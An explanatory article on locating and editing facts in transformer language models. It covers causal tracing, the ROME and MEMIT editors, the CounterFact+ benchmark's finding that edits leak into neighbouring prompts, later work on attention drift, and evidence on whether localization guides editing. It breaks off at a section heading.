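# CounterFact+, the specificity benchmark co-authored by Ioannis Konstas, and what it implies for locating and editing facts in language models

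## How facts are located and rewritten inside a language model

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing what a trained language model says about one chosen fact without retraining the whole model. Retraining is expensive and facts go out of date, so researchers have tried to find the weights (the numbers set during training) that hold a fact and overwrite them. CounterFact+ is a benchmark that tests for one possible failure of this method, in which an edit to one fact disturbs others. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, and Ioannis Konstas of the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics is one of its five authors. The paper's opening example moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. The new fact is deliberately false, so if the model then puts the Louvre in Rome, that is almost certainly because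 of the edit and not its training.

### Facts, layers and memories

Researchers who edit language models write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Louvre, is located in, Paris). They count the fact as present in a model if the model gives "Paris" a high probability as the next word after the prompt "The Louvre is located in". To edit the fact, they keep the subject and relation and replace the object with "Rome".

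Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that served for much of the early editing work. Each layer adds two terms to the vector at every position:

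new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only part that carries information between positions, and in these models it reads only from the current position and earlier ones. It consists of several attention heads, each with its own weights for choosing which positions to read and what to copy from them. On prompts about which sport an athlete plays, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies some heads that read mostly the athlete's name, others that read mostly the words for the relation, and mixed heads that read both. In the Louvre prompt, a head working at the final word "in" can copy the information that earlier layers have built up at "Louvre".

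The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) handles one position at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading it as a memory. It has two weight matrices, and in their notation

MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

The layer compares the incoming vector x with every row of K, the keys. The function f turns each match into a strength, setting negative matches to zero in their model. The output is the sum of the rows of V, the values, weighted by those strengths. To learn what the keys respond to, they sampled 160 from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to passages about television shows, another to passages that end in a time range.

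The same experiments also showed that a layer usually combines many memories rather than retrieving just one. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every memory in it.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which of a model's internal states matter when it recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times.

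In the clean run the model reads "The Louvre is located in" and predicts "Paris", and the experimenter saves every internal state. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Louvre" before the first layer, so the model no longer has a clear view of which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Paris" falls. The last run repeats the corrupted one with a single change: at one chosen layer and one chosen token, the experimenter puts back the state saved from the clean run and lets the rest of the computation continue. If "Paris" recovers, that one state carried much of what the model needed. The measure is the indirect effect:

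indirect effect = P(Paris, subject noised, one state restored) − P(Paris, subject noised)

The total effect is the whole drop that the noise causes, P(Paris, clean) − P(Paris, subject noised).

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. Adding noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, which they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. The discovery was the large effect at this early site. States near the end of the network at the last word of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from them.

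Meng and colleagues then tested the layer's MLP and attention separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. When they froze the MLPs at that token in their noised condition, restoring states in the lowest layers lost its effect; freezing attention produced no such change. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored properties of the subject while processing its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

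Two details complicate the idea that a fact is stored in one place. The MLP figures come from restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighboring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing. The last subject token was also not always decisive, since "Mitsubishi" mattered and "Electric" did not for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. Because the effect was spread over layers, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

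Later work attributed more of factual recall to attention. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the representation at its position, that information about the relation then reaches the final position, and that attention heads there usually extract the matching attribute. Those heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so some of the model's information about the Louvre may be stored outside the MLPs.

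### ROME: writing one fact into one layer

To test their hypothesis, Meng and colleagues built an editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes only the second matrix, W, of one MLP, at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. ROME treats W as a store in which multiplying by a key k returns a value, Wk. A key is a whole pattern of activity across the neurons, whereas the 2020 work treated each neuron as a separate memory.

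The key, k, has to represent the Louvre. To compute it, ROME feeds the model short random texts that end in "Louvre" and averages the inputs to W at the last token of the name.

The value has to make the model answer "Rome". To find it, ROME keeps all weights fixed, replaces the MLP's output at "Louvre" with a trial vector, and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until "Rome" becomes likely after the prompt. A second term in the objective penalizes any change in how the model continues "Louvre is a", so that the model still treats the Louvre as a museum. The final vector is called v.

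What remains is to find a new matrix W′ that returns v for k and otherwise stays close to its old behavior. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the store and those of V their values. ROME solves

minimize ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

The derivation assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtract one equation from the other, write C for KKᵀ, and the unknown old values V drop out:

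W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Nobody has a list of the old keys, but the formula needs only C, which ROME estimates from 100,000 samples of activity on Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, but it can still change every entry of W. In GPT-2 XL, W is a 1,600 × 6,400 matrix with about ten million entries.

The formula also shows where side effects can come from. For any other key q, the output of the layer moves by

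(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction equals one for the Louvre's own key. For another key, it is zero only if the two keys do not overlap, as measured by C⁻¹. ROME keeps the total disturbance over ordinary text as low as the constraint allows, but it does not protect any particular neighbor. The edit also puts other facts about the Louvre at risk. The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at "Louvre" cannot depend on whether later words concern the museum's location, age or architect. The layer therefore outputs something close to v at almost every mention of the museum.

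### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time, and its makers meant it as a tool for studying storage. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, presented, was built for volume. It gives up the demand that each new key return exactly its new value, and instead minimizes the squared error over old and new facts together. With the new keys as columns of K₁ and the new values as columns of V₁, the change to the matrix is

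Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the estimated covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant, which is 15,000 for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. A larger constant preserves old behavior better but makes the model retain the new facts less reliably.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the state at layer 8 that would produce "Rome". Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, ROME with a hard constraint and MEMIT with a soft one. Both scored 92.34 overall when restricted to single edits in a single layer of GPT-J. Spreading edits over several layers helped mainly in very large batches.

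Locate-then-edit methods are still in use. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses MEMIT as its representative example. AlphaEdit, a later related method that tries to confine each change to harmless directions, relies on similar assumptions about how facts are stored.

### How CounterFact scores an edit

An edit has to pass three tests. Efficacy measures whether the model now prefers "Rome" on the exact prompt used for the edit, and generalization measures whether it still does when the prompt is reworded. Specificity measures whether everything else stayed the same.

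The last is the hardest to measure, because "everything else" has no end. An older question-answering test, zsRE, checked one randomly drawn unrelated fact per edit. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on those facts before editing with ROME and 24.2% after it, and Meng and colleagues judged the test too blunt to detect damage: a random fact is rarely close enough to the edited one to suffer. They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, each with prompts about nearby subjects. For the Louvre edit, such a neighborhood prompt would name another sight in Paris, say "The Champs-Élysées is located in". The right answer is still "Paris", and a leaky edit would push it toward "Rome". The Neighborhood Score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model satisfies

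P(Paris) > P(Rome)

Neighbors are a sensible choice given the formula for side effects, since similar subjects should have overlapping keys. But the score compares only two words, and the prompts do not mention the Louvre, the word that triggers the new value. CounterFact+ puts the edited statement before each prompt.

Both methods did well on the original test by 2022 standards. The percentages in the table are from the two papers by Meng and colleagues.

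| Setting | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | FT-L (the same, with capped weight changes) | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME, applied repeatedly | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
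| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning generalized to rewordings of an edited fact but also changed other facts. Capping the weight changes reduced this side effect, but the edits often failed on rewordings. ROME avoided both problems, lowering specificity by less than three points. MEMIT still worked after 10,000 edits, a scale at which ROME had failed, but its specificity fell by about ten points. Some single ROME edits also broke the model. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli later traced this failure to irregularities in ROME's code and fixed it in *Rebuilding ROME*.

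### Three claims that travel together

These results made it easy to slide between three different claims.

One claim is that a model stores a fact at an identifiable place. The main evidence, causal tracing, is indirect because it shows which hidden states carry the information while the model reads a prompt, but not which weights put it there.

Another claim is that the place where tracing locates a fact is the right place to edit it. Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly the place tracing had identified. But a successful edit shows only that changing a layer can override the old answer, and the layer might never have stored that answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that tracing results for individual facts barely predict where an edit will succeed.

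The remaining claim is that an edit in the right place changes nothing else. The other two claims do not imply this, because facts can share weights even when the location is correct. In 2022, the evidence for it came largely from the Neighborhood Score. This claim matters most for safety, since a developer who corrects a dangerous belief in a model needs to know that the correction has not changed the model's behavior in cases nobody tested.

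## What CounterFact+ tested and found

CounterFact+ grew out of "Model editing hazards at the example of ROME", a project that Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates entered in *The Interpretability Hackathon*, run by the AI safety organization Apart Research. According to their abstract in *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, they studied whether a ROME edit also changes the facts that logically follow from it, and whether it has side effects. They found that ROME fails even with symmetric relations, so editing a model to output that A is married to B does not make it output that B is married to A. The work on side effects developed into the 2023 paper. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Barez contributed equally to it, and Konstas is the fourth of its five authors.

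### Loud facts

The benchmark began with a failure that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found through manual testing. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model completed it with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the model's scores for words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". The researchers named this problem "loud facts".

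In hindsight, ROME's design explains the failure. The edited layer puts a new value at "Louvre", and attention heads at every later word can read it, whatever the question. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts never trigger that value, and its score compares the probabilities of only two words, so it would miss a jump in the probability of a third, such as "Vatican".

### One test item, before and after

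One CounterFact entry changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. It comes with ten neighborhood prompts about other native speakers of French, three of them about the politician François Bayrou. A typical one is:

"The native language of Montesquieu is"

In CounterFact+, the same prompt comes directly after the edited statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English."

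The right answer is still "French", and the model still passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the benchmark dynamic because each prompt now depends on the edit being tested.

The extra sentence creates a confound because it places the word "English" just before the question, and language models, edited or not, tend to favor words that appeared recently in the prompt. The unedited model therefore has to be tested in the same way for comparison.

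### The scores

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made each edit separately and measured the Neighborhood Score with and without the added sentence. The last column below is the drop in each edited model's score when the sentence was added, minus the drop in the unedited model's score.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall | Fall beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
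| GPT-2 XL | None | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | |
| | FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GPT-J | None | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | |
| | FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

On the original test, ROME and MEMIT lowered GPT-J's score by at most four points out of 100. When the edited statement preceded the prompt, GPT-J preferred the wrong answer on two thirds of the prompts after a ROME edit, and GPT-2 XL did so on 86%. Sampling error is negligible, since the 99% confidence intervals extend only about half a point either way.

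The unedited GPT-J lost 0.20 too, so the prompt accounts for a little under half of ROME's drop on that model. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the effects of the prompt and the edit simply add up. It also leaves out the damage already detected by the original test. With that damage included, ROME scored 0.30 below the unedited GPT-J on CounterFact+, and MEMIT scored 0.23 below it.

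A second measure, the Neighborhood Magnitude, is the average probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Adding the statement raised it from 0.07 to 0.11 for the unedited GPT-J, even though the Neighborhood Score fell. This is probably because a sentence about someone's language makes the name of any language more likely to come next. After a ROME edit, adding the statement instead lowered the magnitude from 0.05 to −0.12, so the ordinary influence of a recent word cannot explain the whole effect.

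### Why the simple baseline came out ahead

On both models, MEMIT had the highest score of the three editors on CounterFact, but the simple baseline FT-L had the highest score on CounterFact+.

This result is weaker evidence for FT-L than it seems, because an editor that changed nothing would score 0.63 on GPT-J and beat every method in the table. FT-L's edits are also weaker than ROME's, and in the 2022 tests they often failed when the question was reworded. If the model barely applies an edited fact to a rewording of the same question, it is less likely to apply it to a question about Montesquieu. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge FT-L's weakness on rewordings, but their results cover only specificity, so they don't show how much FT-L's edits would affect questions about other subjects if they were as strong as ROME's.

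### Measuring the whole distribution

To catch changes in words like "Vatican", the paper adds a third measure, Neighborhood KL divergence (NKL). KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P(w) is the unedited model's probability for the next word w, and P*(w) the edited model's, then

NKL = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / P*(w) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the edit changed nothing. Both models read the same prompt, so the comparison needs no separate correction for the added sentence.

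On GPT-J, adding the edited statement multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for FT-L. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT ended with a slightly lower divergence than FT-L (9.0 × 10⁻⁶ against 9.5 × 10⁻⁶), so whether FT-L does better on that model depends on the measure.

The published values are too small to be the sum in the formula. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower limit on KL divergence:

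KL ≥ 2 · TV²

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of words. On CounterFact+, the Neighborhood Magnitude was 0.11 for the unedited GPT-J and −0.12 after ROME. If the gap between two words' probabilities shifts by 0.23, at least one of those probabilities must have changed by 0.115 or more, so TV is at least 0.115. The KL divergence is at least 2TV², which makes it at least 0.026. This minimum also holds for averages over many prompts, because the mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean. The paper reports a divergence of 0.000018, less than a thousandth of that minimum.

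The discrepancy probably arises because the code takes an average where the formula has a sum. These models have a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, and 0.000018 × 50,000 is 0.9, which is within the limit. The benchmark's code runs on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. According to PyTorch's documentation, the default setting of its KL function divides by the number of elements and does not return the true divergence. The benchmark's use of this default is an inference from the numbers. If the inference is right, every value for a given model is too small by the same factor, so the rankings and ratios still hold.

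### What the 2023 experiments left open

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested one edit at a time, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and did not test dialogue. They note that they found the failure by inspecting examples by hand, which is slow and could miss other kinds of damage.

It remained unclear whether editing harms larger models less. ROME's score on CounterFact+ rose from 0.11 on GPT-2 medium to 0.14 on GPT-2 XL and 0.33 on GPT-J, but the unedited models' scores rose too, from 0.46 to 0.52 and 0.63. The gap between edited and unedited models showed little trend, at 0.35, 0.38 and 0.30.

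The added sentence contains both the edited subject, Darrieux, and the new object, English, so a poor score does not show which of them misled the model.

### A test without the new object in the prompt

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the CounterFact+ design under the name Distract Neighborhood, using 1,683 facts from CounterFact and a second dataset. GPT-J scored 62.0% before editing and 30.4% after editing with ROME. On the full CounterFact set, the scores were 62.7% and 29.4%, close to the 63% and 33% in the 2023 CounterFact+ paper.

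Their second test, Relation, prompts the model for another attribute of the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the prompt might be "The color of Eiffel Tower is", and the model passes if it assigns the right color a higher probability than "New York". The new object doesn't appear in the prompt, so a model that favors "New York" cannot be repeating a recent word. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove questions whose answers might reasonably change with the edit. For example, an edit that makes the German chemist Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen could reasonably imply a different birthplace, but not a different gender.

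GPT-J's score on this test fell from 79.7% to 11.9% after editing with ROME. On average, the edited model gave the new object a probability of 48.4% and the right answer 3.3%. Naming the subject was enough to make the model produce the new object, even when it made no sense as an answer.

This result matters more in practice than the Montesquieu example. Someone who corrects one fact about a person or a building will expect the model to keep its other knowledge of that subject, and the correction will come up in questions about that same subject. The original Neighborhood Score did not reveal the problem, since it stayed at about 80% after the edit.

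### How attention spreads the edit

Wang and colleagues then investigated how the edit causes the wrong answer. They adapted causal tracing by running the edited model on a Distract Neighborhood prompt, saving its internal states, and copying some of them into the unedited model. Copying six layers of MLP outputs lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.59 percentage points, and copying six layers of attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74. The full edit lowered it by 5.26. An MLP effect was expected near the edited layer, but the attention effect came from higher layers, at the last word of the prompt, in components that ROME had not changed.

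Those heads behave differently because their input has changed. After an edit, some of them attended far more to the edited subject, which Wang and colleagues call attention drift. The more attention drifted on a prompt, the higher the probability of the new object tended to be, with correlations of 0.49 on Distract Neighborhood and 0.62 on Relation.

Correlations like these could have other causes, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ran the edited model with the attention weights in ten consecutive layers replaced by those from the unedited model. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the new object by 54.0% on one of the two tests and 89.6% on the other. The MLP still supplied the new value, so much of the harm depended on how strongly later heads attended to it.

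The drift seems to come from how ROME chooses the value vector v, which can produce the desired answer in two ways. It can supply better information to heads that already attend to the subject, or it can make more heads attend to it. Wang and colleagues blocked the second way in 100 edits of GPT-2 XL by preventing the optimization from working through the attention pattern.

The edits split into two roughly equal groups. In one, the new answer still reached a probability above 95%. All of these edits succeeded on the original prompt, and 91% carried over to rewordings. Their specificity was 40.3%, compared with 16.0% for ordinary ROME and 56.0% with no edit. In the other group, specificity also improved, from 9.0% to 37.7%, but success on the original prompt dropped from 98.4% to 71.4%. So for about half of the facts, ROME's near-perfect success rate relied partly on the same change in attention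 that causes the side effects.

### A partial repair

Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty while the editor is searching for v:

new objective = old objective + γ · Σ KL(attention before edit ‖ attention after edit)

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum includes only heads that now attend to the subject more than any head in the same layer did before the edit, which leaves the other heads free to adapt. These are the results on GPT-J, in percent:

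| Editor | Rewordings | Neighborhood | Distract Neighborhood | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| ROME with SADR | 96.4 | 80.9 | 49.4 | 27.8 |
| MEMIT | 95.5 | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| MEMIT with SADR | 93.2 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 34.7 |

SADR recovered more than half of what ROME had lost on Distract Neighborhood, but less than a quarter of what it had lost on Relation. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject, which limiting attention would not restore. That fits how ROME works, since it replaces the layer's output for the subject regardless of the question that follows.

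Adding SADR to ROME also weakens the edits more than the scores for reworded prompts show. Those scores count how often the new object is more probable than the old one. The new object's average probability on reworded prompts fell from 76.9% to 53.7% with SADR. Part of the gain in specificity may therefore have the same explanation as FT-L's good results on CounterFact+. However, when Wang and colleagues varied the strength of ROME's edits in other ways, such as running fewer optimization steps, SADR gave better specificity for the same degree of success.

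The failure persisted in larger models. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, ROME lowered the Distract Neighborhood score from 58.3% to 8.8%. The model's generated text also became more repetitive, so poorly chosen settings may be partly responsible. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a smaller drop on this test, from 64.3% to 52.2%, but its Relation score fell from 92.7% to 29.4%.

The problem also affects methods other than locate-then-edit. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate side memory, scored 5.9% on Distract Neighborhood with GPT-J. MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes, scored 5.4%, though it had already failed the ordinary neighborhood test. Since neither method relies on a theory of where facts are stored, a mistake in that theory cannot be the only cause of the failure.

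The damage also has limits. When Wang and colleagues put edited statements in front of multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-J answered 74.1% correctly before ROME and 74.4% after. The harm was greatest where the new object competed directly with the right answer. Other combinations of editor and model did worse. PMET, an editor related to MEMIT, lowered GPT-NeoX's score on the same questions from 76.5% to 64.7%.

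### Uptake in later tests

Later test suites have adopted the CounterFact+ approach unevenly. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 311,000 test entries built from Wikidata. Some of its specificity questions start from the edited subject, as in the Relation test, but they do not put the edited statement first. ROME scores between 95% and 97% on specificity there. That average covers several kinds of question, including some with no link to the edit, and counts whether answers stayed the same, so it is not comparable with the 11.9% that Wang and colleagues found. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does add context, but to test whether the edit itself survives. Success after MEMIT edits fell from 90.9% with no context to as low as 69.1% when the preceding sentence contained a word linked to the old answer, such as a mention of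 FIBA before a question about Michael Jordan's sport. A model can pass that test and still give wrong answers about other subjects, such as saying that Montesquieu spoke English. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) compares ten methods on zsRE, CounterFact and a third dataset, but uses neither kind of context and defines specificity as unchanged answers to unrelated queries.

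## Whether knowing where a fact is stored helps to edit it

CounterFact+ measures the side effects of an edit, so its results don't show whether ROME and MEMIT change the right weights. Both methods rely on causal tracing, which found that the MLPs in a model's early and middle layers are, on average, the most important for recalling facts. If the place where tracing locates a fact is also a good place to edit it, editing a given layer should work better for facts traced to that layer than for facts traced elsewhere. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and three colleagues tested this prediction fact by fact.

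### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT edit this model within layers 4 to 9, counting from 1, but causal tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact, Hase and colleagues compared two numbers at nine layers. The first was the tracing effect, defined here as the indirect effect as a share of the total effect of the noise. It is 0 if restoring the MLP outputs around a layer does nothing, and 1 if it brings the right answer back completely. The second was the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability after an edit at that layer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

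At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts traced more strongly to that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They then measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% (R² = 0.947), and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained.

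The 0.947 is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from the failure at that layer. Nearly all the other edits succeeded, so tracing had little left to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, including rewordings and neighborhood prompts, and with GPT-2 XL, the zsRE dataset and a second localization method.

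### Four editing problems closer to tracing

Tracing is meant to locate the old answer, whereas an ordinary edit inserts a new one. This mismatch might explain the lack of correlation, so Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing problem. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the right answer is "Spain".

| Problem | Subject in the prompt | What the edit tries to do |
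|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the ordinary problem) | Clear | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Clear | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more likely |
| Fact Erasure | Clear | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Clear | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more likely |

They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Layer choice now explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance remained unexplained, but adding the tracing results accounted for at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped little even with erasure, where knowing a fact's location ought to be most useful.

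The clearest positive result came from Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact Forcing uses the same noised input as causal tracing and has little practical use. Editing five layers, to match the five that tracing restored, did not strengthen the relationship. Selecting facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either.

### Why the result does not abolish locations

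Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which internal states carry a fact while the model reads a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. These locations can differ because every layer adds to the same running vector. An edit at layer 6 can push that vector so far toward "Sweden" that whatever layers 16 to 20 add about Spain no longer matters. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They acknowledge that this would be surprising, since swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it, which suggests that the point where information enters should matter.

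A fact could therefore be stored in layer 18 and still be changed by an edit in layer 6. The near-zero correlation would also appear if tracing pointed to the wrong layer, or if the fact were spread over many layers, and the experiment cannot distinguish these cases. Tracing did at least identify a good token position for ROME's edits. The experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

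### Editing at random places

If edits can succeed far from where a fact is stored, a successful edit is weak evidence of the fact's location. Yet researchers often change a component that seems responsible for some behavior, see the behavior change, and conclude that they picked the right component. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on a broader behavior, truthfulness.

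They began with an existing method that picks 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. For each head, the method trains a probe, a simple classifier that tells true answers from false ones using only that head's output. It keeps the heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their outputs in the "true" direction. Shifting the outputs worked far better at the chosen heads than at random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), where it often had no noticeable effect.

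However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the shift, so the random heads might have failed only because they received a poor shift. To test this, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at any given set of heads by training a small adjustment on pairs of true and false answers. At the 16 chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as one not restricted to particular heads. At 16 random heads, it was often just as good. They then edited 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the full result, though none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

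Truthfulness is not a single fact, and many parts of a model might influence it. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. But the same logic applies to facts. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. ROME succeeds at almost every layer of GPT-J, so its success at layer 6 is almost no evidence that layer 6 stores the fact. An editing experiment can support a claim about location only if equally well-optimized edits elsewhere do worse.

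### Choosing a layer for a model, or for a fact

Studies from 2026 suggest that tracing is more useful as a rough guide to a whole model than to any one fact. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced rewordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. If tracing showed where the fact is stored, the layer should not change with the wording. However, they tried only a few facts, and the results tended to fall in the same region of the model.

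There may also be little to gain from locating each fact separately. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compares editing each fact at its best layer, found by trying every layer, with editing all facts at one fixed layer. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy was 98.7% with the fixed layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where Gemma 3 12B scored 85.4% with the fixed layer and 93.0% with the best. These gaps probably overstate the value of perfect localization, because the best result from dozens of attempts is partly luck. If one layer works for nearly every fact, that helps explain why tracing individual facts added so little in the 2023 experiments.

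The best fixed layer differs between models, so someone still has to find it. Datta and colleagues do this with gradients, which show how a small change to a layer's weights would affect the model's loss on an answer:

chosen layer = the layer L with the largest Σ ∇_L loss(old answer) · ∇_L loss(new answer)

A layer's score is a sum over a sample of edits, and it is high if the same changes to the layer's weights affect both the old and the new answer. On GPT-2 XL, choosing layers this way improved the overall editing score by an average of 1.9% over causal tracing. On zsRE, it beat randomly chosen layers by 8.7% across three models. Causal tracing also beat random choice, so it gives some information about where to edit.

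Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words using context from both sides instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing effects had faded. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing on both models, so the difference is unlikely to be an artifact of causal tracing. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits at different layers.

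The 0.98 is compatible with the −0.13 from 2023 because Park and Jo compared layers after averaging over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts within one layer. Tracing can rank the layers of a model well and still fail to predict which facts will be easy to edit.

The most favorable report is a study of a speech model, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*. In it, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude that tracing gives useful guidance on where to edit Qwen2-Audio, which answers spoken prompts. In the model's audio encoder, tracing effects were stronger at the first word of the subject than at the last, and edits based on the first word also scored higher (71.7 to 73.3, against 68.5 to 71.1). But they compared only the three layers that tracing ranked highest, with no low-ranked layer as a control. Even among those three, the top-ranked layer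 was not always the best one to edit. When they edited the language part of the model at the last subject word, the third-ranked layer scored 63.9 and the first-ranked layer 56.5.

### Finding the lookup instead of the output

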